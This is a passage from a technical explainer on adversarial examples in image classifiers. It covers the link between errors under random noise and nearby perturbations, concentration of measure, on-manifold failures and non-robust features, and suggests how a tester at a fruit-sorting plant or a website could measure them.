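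A classifier with an ordinary decision boundary can correctly label 99% of the copies of an image with heavy random noise and still misclassify a copy with an imperceptible change. At least for linear classifiers, this explains why robustness to random noise and adversarial failures occur together, which had puzzled people.

### Measurements on real networks

Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues measured how far five of them departed from the formula. For CIFAR-10, they used Mądry and colleagues' ordinary and adversarially trained networks, plus one they had trained themselves on noisy images. For ImageNet, they used two Inception v3 networks, one trained with noise and one without. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. For a linear classifier,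 that error would be 2.33σ from the image.

Most images lay close to that prediction. The adversarially trained network departed from it most, with errors farther from the images than its performance in noise implied. Noise training and adversarial training both improved σ and *d*, but noise training improved σ more and adversarial training improved *d* more.

One photograph of a panda shows both the agreement and its limits. At σ = 0.08, Inception labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle", which predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246. A search for that label found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, only 0.024 away. If the boundary with "indri" were flat, about 38% of the noisy copies would have crossed it. Either the panda's total error rate in noise was far higher than its poodle error rate, or the "indri" boundary curves away from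 most of the noisy copies.

### What the isoperimetric inequality guarantees

Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that makes no assumption about the shape of the boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality says that if a share μ of noisy copies are errors, with μ below one half, then

median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

The two sides of the inequality are equal when the error set is a half-space. Any other error set with the same error rate leaves at least as many noisy copies within a given distance of an error, so a flat boundary is the best a classifier can do. If a classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1, at least half of all noisy copies must be within 0.23 of an error.

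The inequality applies to distances from the noisy copies, though, not from the clean image. A hypothetical classifier could be right about every image within 5.7 of a clean CIFAR-10 image and wrong about every image beyond that distance. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies would fall beyond it. Most of the others would lie close to it, as the theorem requires, but the clean image would be 5.7 from any error. No one would expect a trained network to behave like this, but the theorem permits it. The claim about clean images therefore relies on measurements of five networks, which are good evidence but not a proof.

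When Ford and colleagues ran the search from 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, the distances to the errors it found were close to the theoretical maximum for all five networks. A developer can therefore do little to make noisy images safer from perturbations except reduce errors in noise. For σ = 0.6, the error rate would have to be below one in 10¹⁵ for the typical noisy image to be more than 5.0 from an error.

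### Noise is only one kind of corruption

If adversarial failures and errors in random noise are the same problem, adversarial training should also help with corrupted images. Ford and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images with artificial corruptions at five levels of severity. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five levels except in the last row.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training on noise (σ up to 0.1) |
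|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Shot noise (grain, as in dim light) | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 |
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| Motion blur | 81.2 | 80.5 | 71.6 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | 71.5 |
| Reduced contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | 58.9 |
| Reduced contrast, most severe | 85.7 | 55.3 | 19.4 |

Adversarial training greatly improved accuracy on noise and some kinds of blur. It made no useful difference to motion blur, the kind a conveyor belt is likely to cause, and it reduced accuracy on the most severe loss of contrast by 30 percentage points. Noise training reduced it by 66. This may be because lowering the contrast shrinks the differences that distinguish objects, and these networks have learned to ignore small differences. A plant whose lamps are fading could be worse off with the "robust" network, even though average accuracy over all corruptions rose by nearly five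 points.

Ford and colleagues conclude that researchers on adversarial and corruption robustness are "attacking essentially the same problem in two different ways". Their results support this conclusion for noise, but support something closer to the opposite for fog and contrast. Ford and colleagues themselves describe the relationship as more complicated for these corruptions.

A network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits can resist small adversarial perturbations yet handle even random noise worse than an ordinary network. Mądry and colleagues' robust network classified only 78.2% of images correctly under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Under pepper noise, which scatters specks over the image, it classified 27.5% correctly and the ordinary network 81.4%.

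The digits are almost pure black and white, so a network can cancel small changes by rounding every pixel to one or the other. If the cut-off is halfway, a change of 0.3 to a black pixel disappears. Gaussian noise is unbounded, and at σ = 0.3 it would push about 5% of pure black or white pixels past a halfway cut-off. That is about 37 of the image's 784 pixels, and rounding turns each into a full-strength error. Because rounding is not linear, the linear formula no longer applies. A tester who measured only small perturbations would not have noticed that the network had, in effect, learned a defence specific to them. The same defence would work less well on photographs, which have many intermediate shades.

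### Spheres, and why photographs differ

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, goes further than the argument from noise by linking nearby errors to mistakes on ordinary, uncorrupted data in a synthetic task. The classifier has to identify which of two concentric spheres a point is on, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. A network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million new ones, but a gradient search confined to the sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

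The explanation is again that high-dimensional spheres have nearly all their surface near the equator. Suppose a classifier gets a share *p* of the inner sphere right, where *p* is at least one half. The arrangement of errors that keeps them furthest from everything else is a single cap around one pole, and even that gives an average distance of only about

Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√*n*.

At 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, the limit on the average distance to the nearest error is 0.10. Cutting the error rate ten-thousandfold, to one in a million, only raises the limit to 0.21. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and wherever they could measure an error rate, the distance was close to this limit. For such data, moving errors much farther away therefore requires making them much rarer. However, a simpler network whose form suited the task learned the boundary exactly when given unlimited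 data, and had no errors.

This kind of result depends on concentration of measure, the tendency of some high-dimensional distributions to place most points close to any set that contains a modest share of them. If photographs were distributed this way, a test error of 5% would be enough to guarantee errors close to most images, and every perturbation failure would result from ordinary test error. But photographs vary a great deal in a few directions, such as overall brightness, and very little in most others, unlike points spread evenly over a sphere.

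Gilmer and colleagues compared the errors of trained networks on MNIST with an invented error set. They drew a plane across the direction in which the digits vary most and counted the 1% of digits beyond it as errors. The average digit was 6.59 from this set. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, about a fifth as far. Mądry and colleagues' robust network had twice the error rate, 1.4%, but its nearest known errors were about 5.0 away. No such improvement would have been possible on the spheres, where the ordinary networks were already near the limit.

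Later work extended the measurement to colour photographs. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated how slowly an error set could spread in benchmark collections and found a large gap between that limit and the best robust networks of the time. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) found a wider gap in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*. They looked for a half-space that contained about 5% of CIFAR-10 images and had as few others as possible within an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255. The best one had only 6.3% of images inside it or within that distance, whereas the earlier method had given 18.1%. Their method seems reliable, since it gave 26.4% on artificial data for which the theoretical answer is 26.0%.

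Geometrically, a classifier with a 5% error rate could withstand perturbations on nearly 94% of images. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison withstands them on 75.3%. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration does not explain the vulnerability of current classifiers. But they show only that a set of errors with this geometry exists, and acknowledge that there may be no way to train a classifier that has it.

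Theorists have since turned to what data must be like for robust classifiers to exist. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that the data must be packed into small regions of the space of possible images, apart from trivial cases such as always answering "dog" when 95% of the pictures are dogs. (The paper also calls this "concentration", but here it makes robustness possible rather than impossible.) *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) adds that the regions for different labels must also be well separated, and that checking for packing in real photographs is generally intractable. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the sphere result probably does not by itself explain adversarial examples in practice.

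The result for spheres therefore doesn't show that the sorter's ordinary error rate made a failing perturbation of an apple photograph inevitable. The sorter may have errors much closer to its images than that rate requires.

### From a nearby error back to noise

So far the inference has run from frequent errors in noise to errors nearby. The plant needs the reverse, because its tester starts with a perturbation and wants to know whether noise will cause mistakes too. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, show how weak that inference can be. Suppose a flat boundary lies at distance *d* from an image, and a tester draws noisy copies evenly from a ball of radius *r* around it, where *r* is at least *d*. They prove that

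P(a noisy copy is an error) ≤ ½(1 − *d*²/*r*²)^(*n*/2).

For a CIFAR-10 image and a radius ten times the distance to the error, the probability is at most one in ten million.

They tested this with networks that each told two CIFAR-10 classes apart, such as aeroplanes and cats. They moved each correctly classified image along the gradient until its label changed, which worked for about 90% of test images in a typical network. For each of those images, they drew 2,000 random perturbations at several multiples of the length that had changed the label. At twice that length, at least one of the 2,000 caused an error for only 0.17% of images. The share rose to 2.6% at five times the length and 40.6% at ten times. For two standard ImageNet networks, the share at ten times the length was only 2.5% and 1.4%.

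Sutton and colleagues call it a paradox that classifiers are stable in noise but unstable under attack. Their finding is consistent with Ford and colleagues' because the two papers used noise of different strengths. By Ford and colleagues' formula, noise must be 24 times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation to cause a 1% error rate on CIFAR-10, and 167 times as long on ImageNet. Noise only ten times as long should cause hardly any errors, even when the formula holds exactly.

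Sutton and colleagues found errors in random noise for 40.6% of CIFAR-10 images, which is surprisingly many. With a chance of one in ten million per draw, 2,000 draws should expose errors for at most about 0.02% of images. The most likely reason for the difference is that they searched in a single direction, so the true nearest error was often closer than the one they found. If the nearest error were half as far away, the chance per draw would be around 0.3%, and 2,000 draws would almost certainly include an error.

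Noise also finds errors more easily when the boundary is flat, because everything beyond it is an error. A nearby error may instead lie in a small pocket, which a gradient search can enter but random noise almost always misses. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show slices through the space around one image in which a network's boundary is almost flat in some directions and sharply curved in others. In some slices shown by Ford and colleagues, the search and the noise reached errors with different labels. Knowing that an error exists and how far away it is therefore does not establish a minimum rate at which noise will find it.

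In recent comparisons of training methods, the link between robustness to random noise and robustness to adversarial perturbations is consistently uneven. Zhang and colleagues conclude in *PRBench* that adversarial training improves both, while noise training improves only robustness to noise. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on random noise of up to 0.03 per pixel value. The network kept its label on 99.12% of noisy copies of images it had classified correctly, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was zero.

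The linear formula predicts much the same result without any pockets. Random noise of up to 0.03 per value shifts an image towards or away from a flat boundary with a standard deviation of about 0.017. An attacker who may change all 3,072 values by 0.03 can move the image up to 1.66 towards the boundary if the weights are equal. An image between 0.04 and 1.66 from the boundary would therefore be classified correctly under at least 99% of the noise but misclassified under the attack. The network's two scores are consistent with Ford and colleagues' account.

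Training on Gaussian noise can also make a network more robust to noise. Under noise of up to 0.12, a network that Zhang and colleagues trained this way kept its label 85.3% of the time, compared with 94.9% for an adversarially trained one. Counted over all images, however, both figures are about 80%. A 2026 method further separates robustness to noise from robustness to attack. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang and colleagues report that it is more robust to random perturbations than ordinary adversarial training but slightly less accurate under attack.

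### Measuring both on one classifier

A tester can find out which explanation fits a particular classifier by measuring both quantities on the same images. The procedure below adapts Ford and colleagues' comparison, and its sample sizes are suggestions.

1. Take 200 images that the classifier gets right, from the camera it will be used with.
2. For each, search for the smallest ℓ2 change that causes an error, with several restarts, and record its length *d*.
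3. Add Gaussian noise to 2,000 copies of the same image and count the errors. Raise or lower σ until about 1% of the copies, or 20, are wrong.
4. Check that people can still label the noisy copies. If they cannot, lower σ and use the error rate at that level instead.
5. Calculate the distance that a flat boundary would give, 2.33σ for a 1% error rate, and divide *d* by it.

A ratio near 1 means that the perturbation is about where we would expect it from the errors in noise. A ratio far below 1 suggests a pocket or a curved boundary. A ratio above 1 is harder to interpret because the search may have missed a closer error.

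The tester should add noise at the point where it would arise in use. Ford and colleagues trained an Inception network with noise, and it classified 57% of images correctly under the most severe Gaussian noise when their program passed the images straight to it. It classified only 10% correctly on the published versions of the same test images, which were saved as JPEG files, although people could hardly see the difference between the two versions.

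The plant also needs to know how much noise its camera produces. Suppose the nearest error to an apple photograph is 0.23 away and the ratio is exactly 1. At σ = 0.1, the sorter misjudges 1% of noisy copies. At σ = 0.05 it misjudges about one in 600,000, and at σ = 0.02 fewer than one in 10³⁰. So even with a ratio of 1, a camera with little noise may never cause such an error. The tester can estimate σ by photographing one stationary apple a few hundred times and measuring how much each pixel varies. If that σ is close to the level that causes 1% errors, the perturbation has exposed a practical fault. If it is a fifth of that level, the plant would do better to work on motion blur and fading lamps.

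For the website, noise is useful mainly as a quick check on claims about defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that had seemed to work only because they kept the attack from getting useful gradients, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. A supposedly robust filter that does no better than an ordinary one in noise is therefore suspect, though the MNIST network shows that a real defence can fail this check. Passing the check is only weak evidence of adversarial robustness, as the network trained on noise shows.

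## Check whether the failing images could come from the data

Camera noise can change a photograph's pixels in any combination, but the photographs a classifier receives otherwise differ in far fewer ways. At the packing plant, apples turn, ripen and roll off centre, and the lamps dim. If a failing image differs from a real photograph in one of these ways, the sorter could receive it, and the failure is an ordinary mistake that the test set happened not to cover. If no apple under any lamp could produce the image, the plant has more reason to disregard it.

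An MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and almost any random choice of values for them looks like static. Images of a 7 vary in slant, width, thickness and a limited number of other ways, while the background pixels near the edge stay black. The digits therefore occupy a thin region of the space of possible images. Researchers call this region the data manifold. A 7 with a grey speck in the corner lies off the manifold and has zero probability under the data distribution, though anyone can still read it. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* estimates that photographs of one CIFAR-10 class vary in only about 10 to 20 independent ways, out of the 3,072 that the pixels would allow.

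A two-pixel image shows how a classifier can be right on the manifold but wrong just beside it. Suppose the first pixel shows the fruit and the second shows the background, which is always 0 in the data. A classifier multiplies the first by 1 and the second by −20, adds the results, subtracts 100, and outputs "sound" if the total is positive. The image (110, 0) scores 10. Training never corrects the weight of −20, because it multiplies a zero in every training image and so has no effect. But brightening the background by one step lowers the score to −10 and changes the label. Changing the label by darkening the fruit alone would take at least 10 steps.

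### Searching on and off the manifold

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) tests whether real adversarial examples work like this, using a task built to have a known manifold. Its FONTS collection contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, which a program shifts, shears, scales and rotates at random. An image that the program cannot produce is off the manifold. The paper also uses EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) and CelebA (photographs of faces, which the networks sort into male and female). Nobody knows the manifolds of these collections, so the paper approximates them with a generative model trained for each class. Each model has an encoder and a decoder, like the autoencoders described earlier, and *z* stands for the encoder's output.

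They trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images, five at each size, and attacked each network in two ways. The ordinary search was projected gradient descent on the pixels, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. The on-manifold search changed the decoder's input instead:

max over ζ of *L*(θ, decoder(*z* + ζ), *y*), with no entry of ζ larger than 0.3.

For FONTS, the program that generated the images served as the decoder. The success rate is the share of correctly classified test images for which a search finds an error. Stutz and colleagues report four findings.

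**Ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold almost at right angles.** For each failing FONTS image, a search for the closest image that the program could produce with the same letter and typeface almost always returned the original, so nearly the whole length of the perturbation led away from the manifold. The result was the same on EMNIST, where the manifold was approximated by a flat surface through the original and 50 similar images. The paper's explanation is that a well-trained network has a loss near zero everywhere on the manifold around an image. Moving along the manifold then hardly changes the loss, so the gradient must point away from the manifold.

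The angle alone is weak evidence for that explanation, because a random change would also be nearly at a right angle to the surface. For a 784-pixel image and a 50-dimensional surface, on average only 50/784, or about 6%, of a random change's squared length lies along the surface. That corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees.

**Adversarial examples also exist on the data manifold.** They were much harder to find than ordinary perturbations, which look like random speckle. The on-manifold examples look like deliberate edits, such as an 8 with its tail removed or a pullover with its collar removed.

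**On-manifold failures become rarer as test error falls.** With more training images, networks made fewer mistakes on the test set, and the on-manifold search found failures less often. The relationship was clearest on FONTS and EMNIST and weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the generated images were less like the network's real errors.

**Resistance to ordinary adversarial examples barely changes with more data.** As the training set grew, test error fell but the success rate of the pixel search stayed roughly constant, except in networks with adversarial training. For one simple type of network, the success rate stayed near 100% at every training set size, so it could not show whether resistance had improved. On CelebA, however, Stutz and colleagues also measured the average size of the perturbations and reached the same conclusion.

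The plant can therefore improve its sorter by buying more labelled photographs without making pixel perturbations more effective, but it should not expect the perturbations to become less effective either. This is consistent with adversarial training usually lowering accuracy, because Stutz and colleagues varied the amount of data and kept the training method fixed.

### Training on the on-manifold failures

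If on-manifold failures are ordinary mistakes, training on them should improve ordinary accuracy. Stutz and colleagues tested this by searching for on-manifold failures throughout training. On FONTS, this reduced test error considerably, especially with few training images. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST and mostly disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, where the generative model represented the data less accurately. The benefit returned when they replaced the generative model with a search for the worst combination of shift, shear, scale and rotation. Ordinary adversarial training, by contrast, needed 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the accuracy of normal training.

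The method depends on the label staying correct. When a single generative model covered every class, the search sometimes turned one character into another, and training on the resulting images slightly reduced accuracy.

Results on photographs are inconsistent. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports that such training raised accuracy on unaltered images from 74.72% to 78.10% for ImageNet but lowered it from 91.80% to 78.93% for CIFAR-10. A tester should therefore measure how the training affects accuracy on unaltered images before recommending it.

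### Possible images can still be very rare

An on-manifold failure is a mistake on an image that the data could contain, so each one is a failure to generalize. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold robustness is "essentially generalization", but a search can find a mistake however rare it is, while test error depends on how often mistakes occur. Classifier A from the earlier example misclassified one neighbour in a million. If all the neighbours lay on the manifold, it would fail an on-manifold search on every image and its test error would still be negligible.

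Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, found networks close to this extreme. They trained networks to tell apart points from two separate regions of a high-dimensional space, a task simple enough for a decision tree. Even when networks had over 99% accuracy, a search found an error inside the correct region near almost every test point, until the training set became very large. Going from 20 dimensions to 100 raised the number of points needed for robustness almost a hundredfold, and in 500 dimensions ten million points were not enough. Adding 20,000 of the failures to a training set of 100,000 made no difference. When they repeated the search in 20 dimensions, a robust network failed on about 14% of points, but networks trained from new random starting parameters failed on 99%.

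They then searched for failures in rendered pictures of three-dimensional objects, changing only the camera or the lights and staying within the range used for training. Moving the camera produced an error in over 71% of cases, with an average change of 1.83% in its position, and changing the lighting produced one in 42%. These failures resemble what a packing plant might encounter more than speckle does. They are also less surprising than the results for the simple task, because the networks were not very accurate. A standard one classified only 75% of random pictures of the same objects correctly, and a classifier that gets so many ordinary views wrong is likely to make errors near many of the views it gets right.

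An on-manifold failure shows that a mistake is possible. To learn how often it happens, the plant has to sample real apples or estimate how often the lamps and camera reach the settings that cause it.

### A task with exact labels

Generative models are imperfect, and if a change to an image alters its correct label, a correct prediction can be mistaken for a failure. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, avoided both problems with Squiggles, a collection of curves drawn in images of 60 by 60 pixels. The task is to classify whether a curve crosses itself. Each curve is a sum of 300 waves described by 1,200 random numbers, and a program can calculate the correct label from the curve. The researchers could therefore recompute the label whenever they changed those numbers, instead of copying the old one.

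They trained a network on 66 million curves, about 55 times the number of images in ImageNet's training set. The network classified 98.75% of new curves correctly. Its accuracy under each search was as follows.

| Search | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.75% |
| Over the numbers that describe the curve | 94.8% |
| Over the pixels, ℓ2 budget 0.15 | 12.86% |

Restricting the search to the manifold cut the errors from about 87% of images to about 5%. The exact size of this reduction depends on the pixel budget, because changes to pixels and changes to curve descriptions are measured in different units. But the 5% is the highest error rate (94.8% accuracy) from nine sizes of change to the description, so a poor choice of size does not explain the gap. Larger changes caused fewer errors because they often made a curve easier to classify.

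The remaining failures resembled hard test cases. Kindermans and Staats measured a curve's difficulty by how small a change to its description could change its true label. The smallest change they tried could do this for about 6% of all curves, compared with 53% of those the network misclassified without any attack. On-manifold failures were usually closer to the true boundary than typical curves but not as close as these ordinary mistakes, and many look ambiguous to people. Failures from the pixel search included curves with large, obvious crossings.

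Even here, on-manifold robustness differed from accuracy. The search raised the error rate from 1.25% to 5.2%, and from 0.41% to 1.38% with larger images of 120 by 120 pixels.

In another experiment, Kindermans and Staats widened the manifold by adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.08 to the training images. Accuracy under the pixel search rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. They take this as further support for the manifold account, but the experiment can't distinguish that account from the link between noise and nearby errors, which predicts the same result. By the flat-boundary formula, a network that misclassifies 1% of copies at σ = 0.08 has its nearest error about 0.19 away, just outside the budget of 0.15.

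Kindermans and Staats do not expect noise training to work as well on photographs. The larger images already needed twice the perturbation budget for the same change per pixel, and at that budget the noise-trained network's accuracy fell to 88.52%. Photographs also have ambiguous labels, and nobody has 55 times as many photographs with perfect labels.

### Objections to the manifold account

Networks also fail on the manifold, including on the synthetic spheres discussed earlier, so being off the manifold can't fully explain their failures. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* rejects the off-manifold account as a full explanation for the same reason.

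Researchers also disagree about why the directions off the manifold matter so much. In the two-pixel example, the harmful weight was left over from before training. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes instead that training actively uses these directions. In this model, the boundary between two labels first moves close to the whole manifold. Training then bends it into shallow dimples, so that it passes just below the cats, for example, and just above the other pictures. If the network's confidence changes steeply at right angles to the manifold, shallow dimples are enough to separate the labels, but they leave the boundary very close to every image.

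To test this, Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with an autoencoder and split each perturbation into a part along the manifold and a part away from it. In their examples, the part away from the manifold was almost enough to change the label by itself. The part along it hardly affected the network's scores but made visual sense, such as turning the grass blue when the perturbation was meant to change an aeroplane into a ship.

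The part leading away is also much longer, so this doesn't establish that each off-manifold direction is more harmful. Xiao and colleagues made a fairer comparison on CIFAR-10 by allowing the search equal numbers of directions. Accuracy fell to 12% when the search could use only the 500 directions in which photographs of a class vary most, and to 22% with the 500 in which they vary least. With no restriction, it fell to 5.27%. The directions in which photographs vary most were thus at least as harmful, and the others may cause most of the errors because there are so many of them. But a class is thought to vary in only 10 to 20 directions, so moving along the top 500 can still produce an image that no camera would.

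A more refined account is that training on photographs leaves a network with little information about which other images fall outside a class. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* examines all the images that a network assigns to one class with over 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these images vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, and random examples look like static. Across 18 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack had confident regions of lower dimension, though even the most robust had about 250 dimensions by the same measure. This is a correlation, but it fits the account.

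### Photographs and diffusion models

For photographs, the evidence depends on how well a generative model imitates the manifold. Xiao and colleagues searched the inputs of such a model for images that an ImageNet network misclassifies. This search reduced the network's accuracy from 74.72% to 0.26%, and the ordinary pixel search reduced it to zero. With ordinary adversarial training, accuracy was 38.88% under the pixel search but only 7.23% under the generative search.

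This looks like the opposite of the Squiggles result. Either ImageNet networks make mistakes near almost every realistic photograph, or many of the generated images were off the true manifold or no longer showed the original class. The second possibility is serious. Xiao and colleagues tried to preserve the label by using models that generate one class at a time, but they note that the pictures can differ a lot from the originals. In the human checks described earlier, only 9% of one generator's valid house numbers still showed the original digit.

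Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step, produce more convincing photographs. A tester can steer one by adding the classifier's gradient at every step, so that the finished picture gets a wrong label. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) shows that this often produces an ordinary adversarial perturbation. The picture is nearly the same as the one the model would have made without steering, and the small difference causes the error.

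Collins and colleagues therefore average the gradient over several transformed copies of the image, which weakens tiny perturbations, and prompt the diffusion model for a mixture of two classes, such as a burger and a banana. When they used one ImageNet network to guide the diffusion model and chose a wrong class similar to the true one, an average of 64% of the pictures also fooled eight other networks. The figure was 7% for projected gradient descent and 6% for unaltered photographs. Mistakes that several networks share are more likely to be ordinary errors.

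A picture made from two classes may show both, so an answer counted as a mistake, such as "banana", may be right. Collins and colleagues report that visible artefacts also inflated the success rate when they targeted random wrong classes on the largest network. Of three sets of pictures, the one that fooled the most networks was the least similar to a collection of photographs that classifiers often get wrong. It scored 95.9 on a measure where lower means more similar, compared with 92.7 for plain steering and 77.3 for the new method with random wrong classes.

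*Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (Lee and Lee, 2026) explains one way that steering leaves the manifold. The classifier needs a clean image at each step, but the diffusion model has a noisy one, *t* × image + (1 − *t*) × noise. Some models estimate the clean image directly, while others estimate the noise and subtract it, which multiplies any error in the estimate by (1 − *t*)/*t*. At an early step with *t* = 0.01, the error becomes 99 times as large.

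Lee and Lee tested this with artificial data on two crossed lines in a 512-dimensional space. After steering, 93.3% of points were on the lines when the model estimated clean data, 21.5% when it estimated the difference between clean data and noise, and 0.5% when it estimated noise. They set the tolerance so that 95% of genuine points would pass, so the best model nearly matched genuine data. On bird photographs, two models steered equally well as measured by the classifier, at about 26.6% accuracy, but one produced pictures noticeably less like real photographs of the intended species. A tester therefore can't judge from a high success rate whether the generated failures are realistic.

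### Sorting failures by their distance from the data

A tester who has the original image *x* and the failing copy *x*′ can measure how much of the change leads away from real photographs. The plant could photograph each of a few test apples 60 times as the apple turns and the lamps dim. The tester could then fit a flat surface through the original and 50 of the other photographs, and split the change into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it. If the change has length 5, with 3 along the surface and 4 perpendicular to it, then 16/25, or 64%, of its squared length leads away from the surface.

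The tester should compare that percentage with the score of a random change, which would be about 99.97% for an image of 150,000 values and a 50-dimensional surface. A score of 99% would therefore mean that the failure follows the data far more than a random change would. The tester should also measure how far the unused photographs of the same apple are from the surface, since even genuine images will not lie exactly on it.

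The results suggest what to do with each failure:

- If the failing image is no farther from the surface than the unused photographs and much of the change runs along it, treat the failure as a possible ordinary mistake. Try to reproduce it by turning the apple or adjusting the lamps, and then estimate how often those conditions occur.
- If the image is much farther away than any unused photograph, leave it out of estimates of everyday accuracy, but keep it for any test that assumes an attacker.
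- If the two measurements disagree, record the failure as doubtful unless the camera can reproduce it.

Distance alone cannot show whether an image could come from the data. Camera noise with a standard deviation of two brightness steps moves an image of 150,000 values by about 775 steps in ℓ2 distance. A perturbation that changes every value by one step moves it by only 387, so the result would count as close to the data, even though noise would almost never produce that pattern. A distance test can also reject genuine photographs, because rotating an apple does not move its image in a straight line through pixel space.

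A generative model can follow such curves better than a flat surface can, but the tester then measures distance from what the model has learned. If its training data included no russet apples, a real one will appear to be far from the data. The sorting is most trustworthy when the tester controls the conditions, as with rendered objects or a fixed camera, and least trustworthy for a collection as varied as ImageNet.

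The website can use this method on its own test images but not to screen uploads, because it doesn't have the unperturbed originals to compare them with. Stutz and colleagues note the same limit for their own measurement. The website should take failures far from the data as seriously as those close to it, because an uploader can submit either just as easily. The distance mainly helps the website choose a remedy. More training pictures may fix failures close to the data, but the experiments with larger training sets give little reason to expect that they would fix failures far from it.

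## Find out whether a failure reflects a learned pattern or one model's quirk

Suppose the packing plant trains its sorter again on the same photographs, starting from different random parameters, and shows the new sorter the images that the old one got wrong. If the new sorter makes the same mistakes, the cause is something both networks share, such as the photographs or the task. If it gets the images right, the mistakes probably came from the old sorter's particular parameters. An image's distance from the data doesn't show which cause is responsible, because two networks can share a mistake on an image that no camera would produce. The cause affects the remedy, since a mistake that comes from the photographs is likely to return each time the plant retrains.

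### Patterns that a tiny change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that perturbations often work by altering patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For a task with two labels, written *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if

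average of *y* · *f*(*x*) ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero,

and robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after the worst perturbation δ within the budget:

average of [ min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero.

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

Suppose that bruised apples are 40 brightness steps darker than sound ones. Suppose also that the skin of a sound apple has a faint grain, with alternate pixels one step lighter and one step darker, and that bruising reverses this grain. Each feature predicts the label perfectly, so each scores 1 on the first condition. A perturbation of 2 steps per pixel lowers the score for darkness only to 0.9, but it reverses the grain and so lowers the score for grain to −1. No inspector would notice the grain, but ordinary training makes no distinction between the two features, because a network will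 use whatever lowers the loss.

### Training on labels that look wrong

To find out whether real collections contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images whose labels look wrong to people.

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Choose a wrong "target" class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every class to the next one on the list. (The random choice occasionally picks the correct class.)
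3. Perturb the image until the network assigns it to the target class. The ℓ2 budget was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's animal classes into nine.
4. Label the perturbed image with the target class. A picture of a cat, still plainly a cat, might now have the label "dog".
5. Train a new network on these images and labels only.
6. Test the new network on ordinary, unaltered test images with their correct labels.

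| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, target labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Under the fixed rule, the new network never saw a correctly labelled cat in training, so if it had learned what cats look like to people, it would have given every cat the wrong label. The only useful information linking the images to their new labels was in the perturbations, and it also helped the network classify unaltered photographs.

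This is hard to reconcile with plain overfitting, in which a network memorises chance details of its training images. If the perturbations had exploited quirks of the first network, the second would have learned those quirks and done no better on new photographs. A failure of this kind is therefore a mismatch with human vision, in which the network relies on something that predicts the label but that people neither see nor expect to affect the answer.

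The random-label figures are weaker evidence than they look, because perturbations towards a random target also add faint traces of robust features (Goh, 2019, *Robust Feature Leakage*). A simple classifier that could use only robust features reached 23.5% on CIFAR-10 after training on the random-label images. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that total matches the Restricted ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, and 23.5% is more than a third of that. With the fixed rule, the same classifier scored 6.81%, which is below chance, so the 43.7% from that rule is the safer figure.

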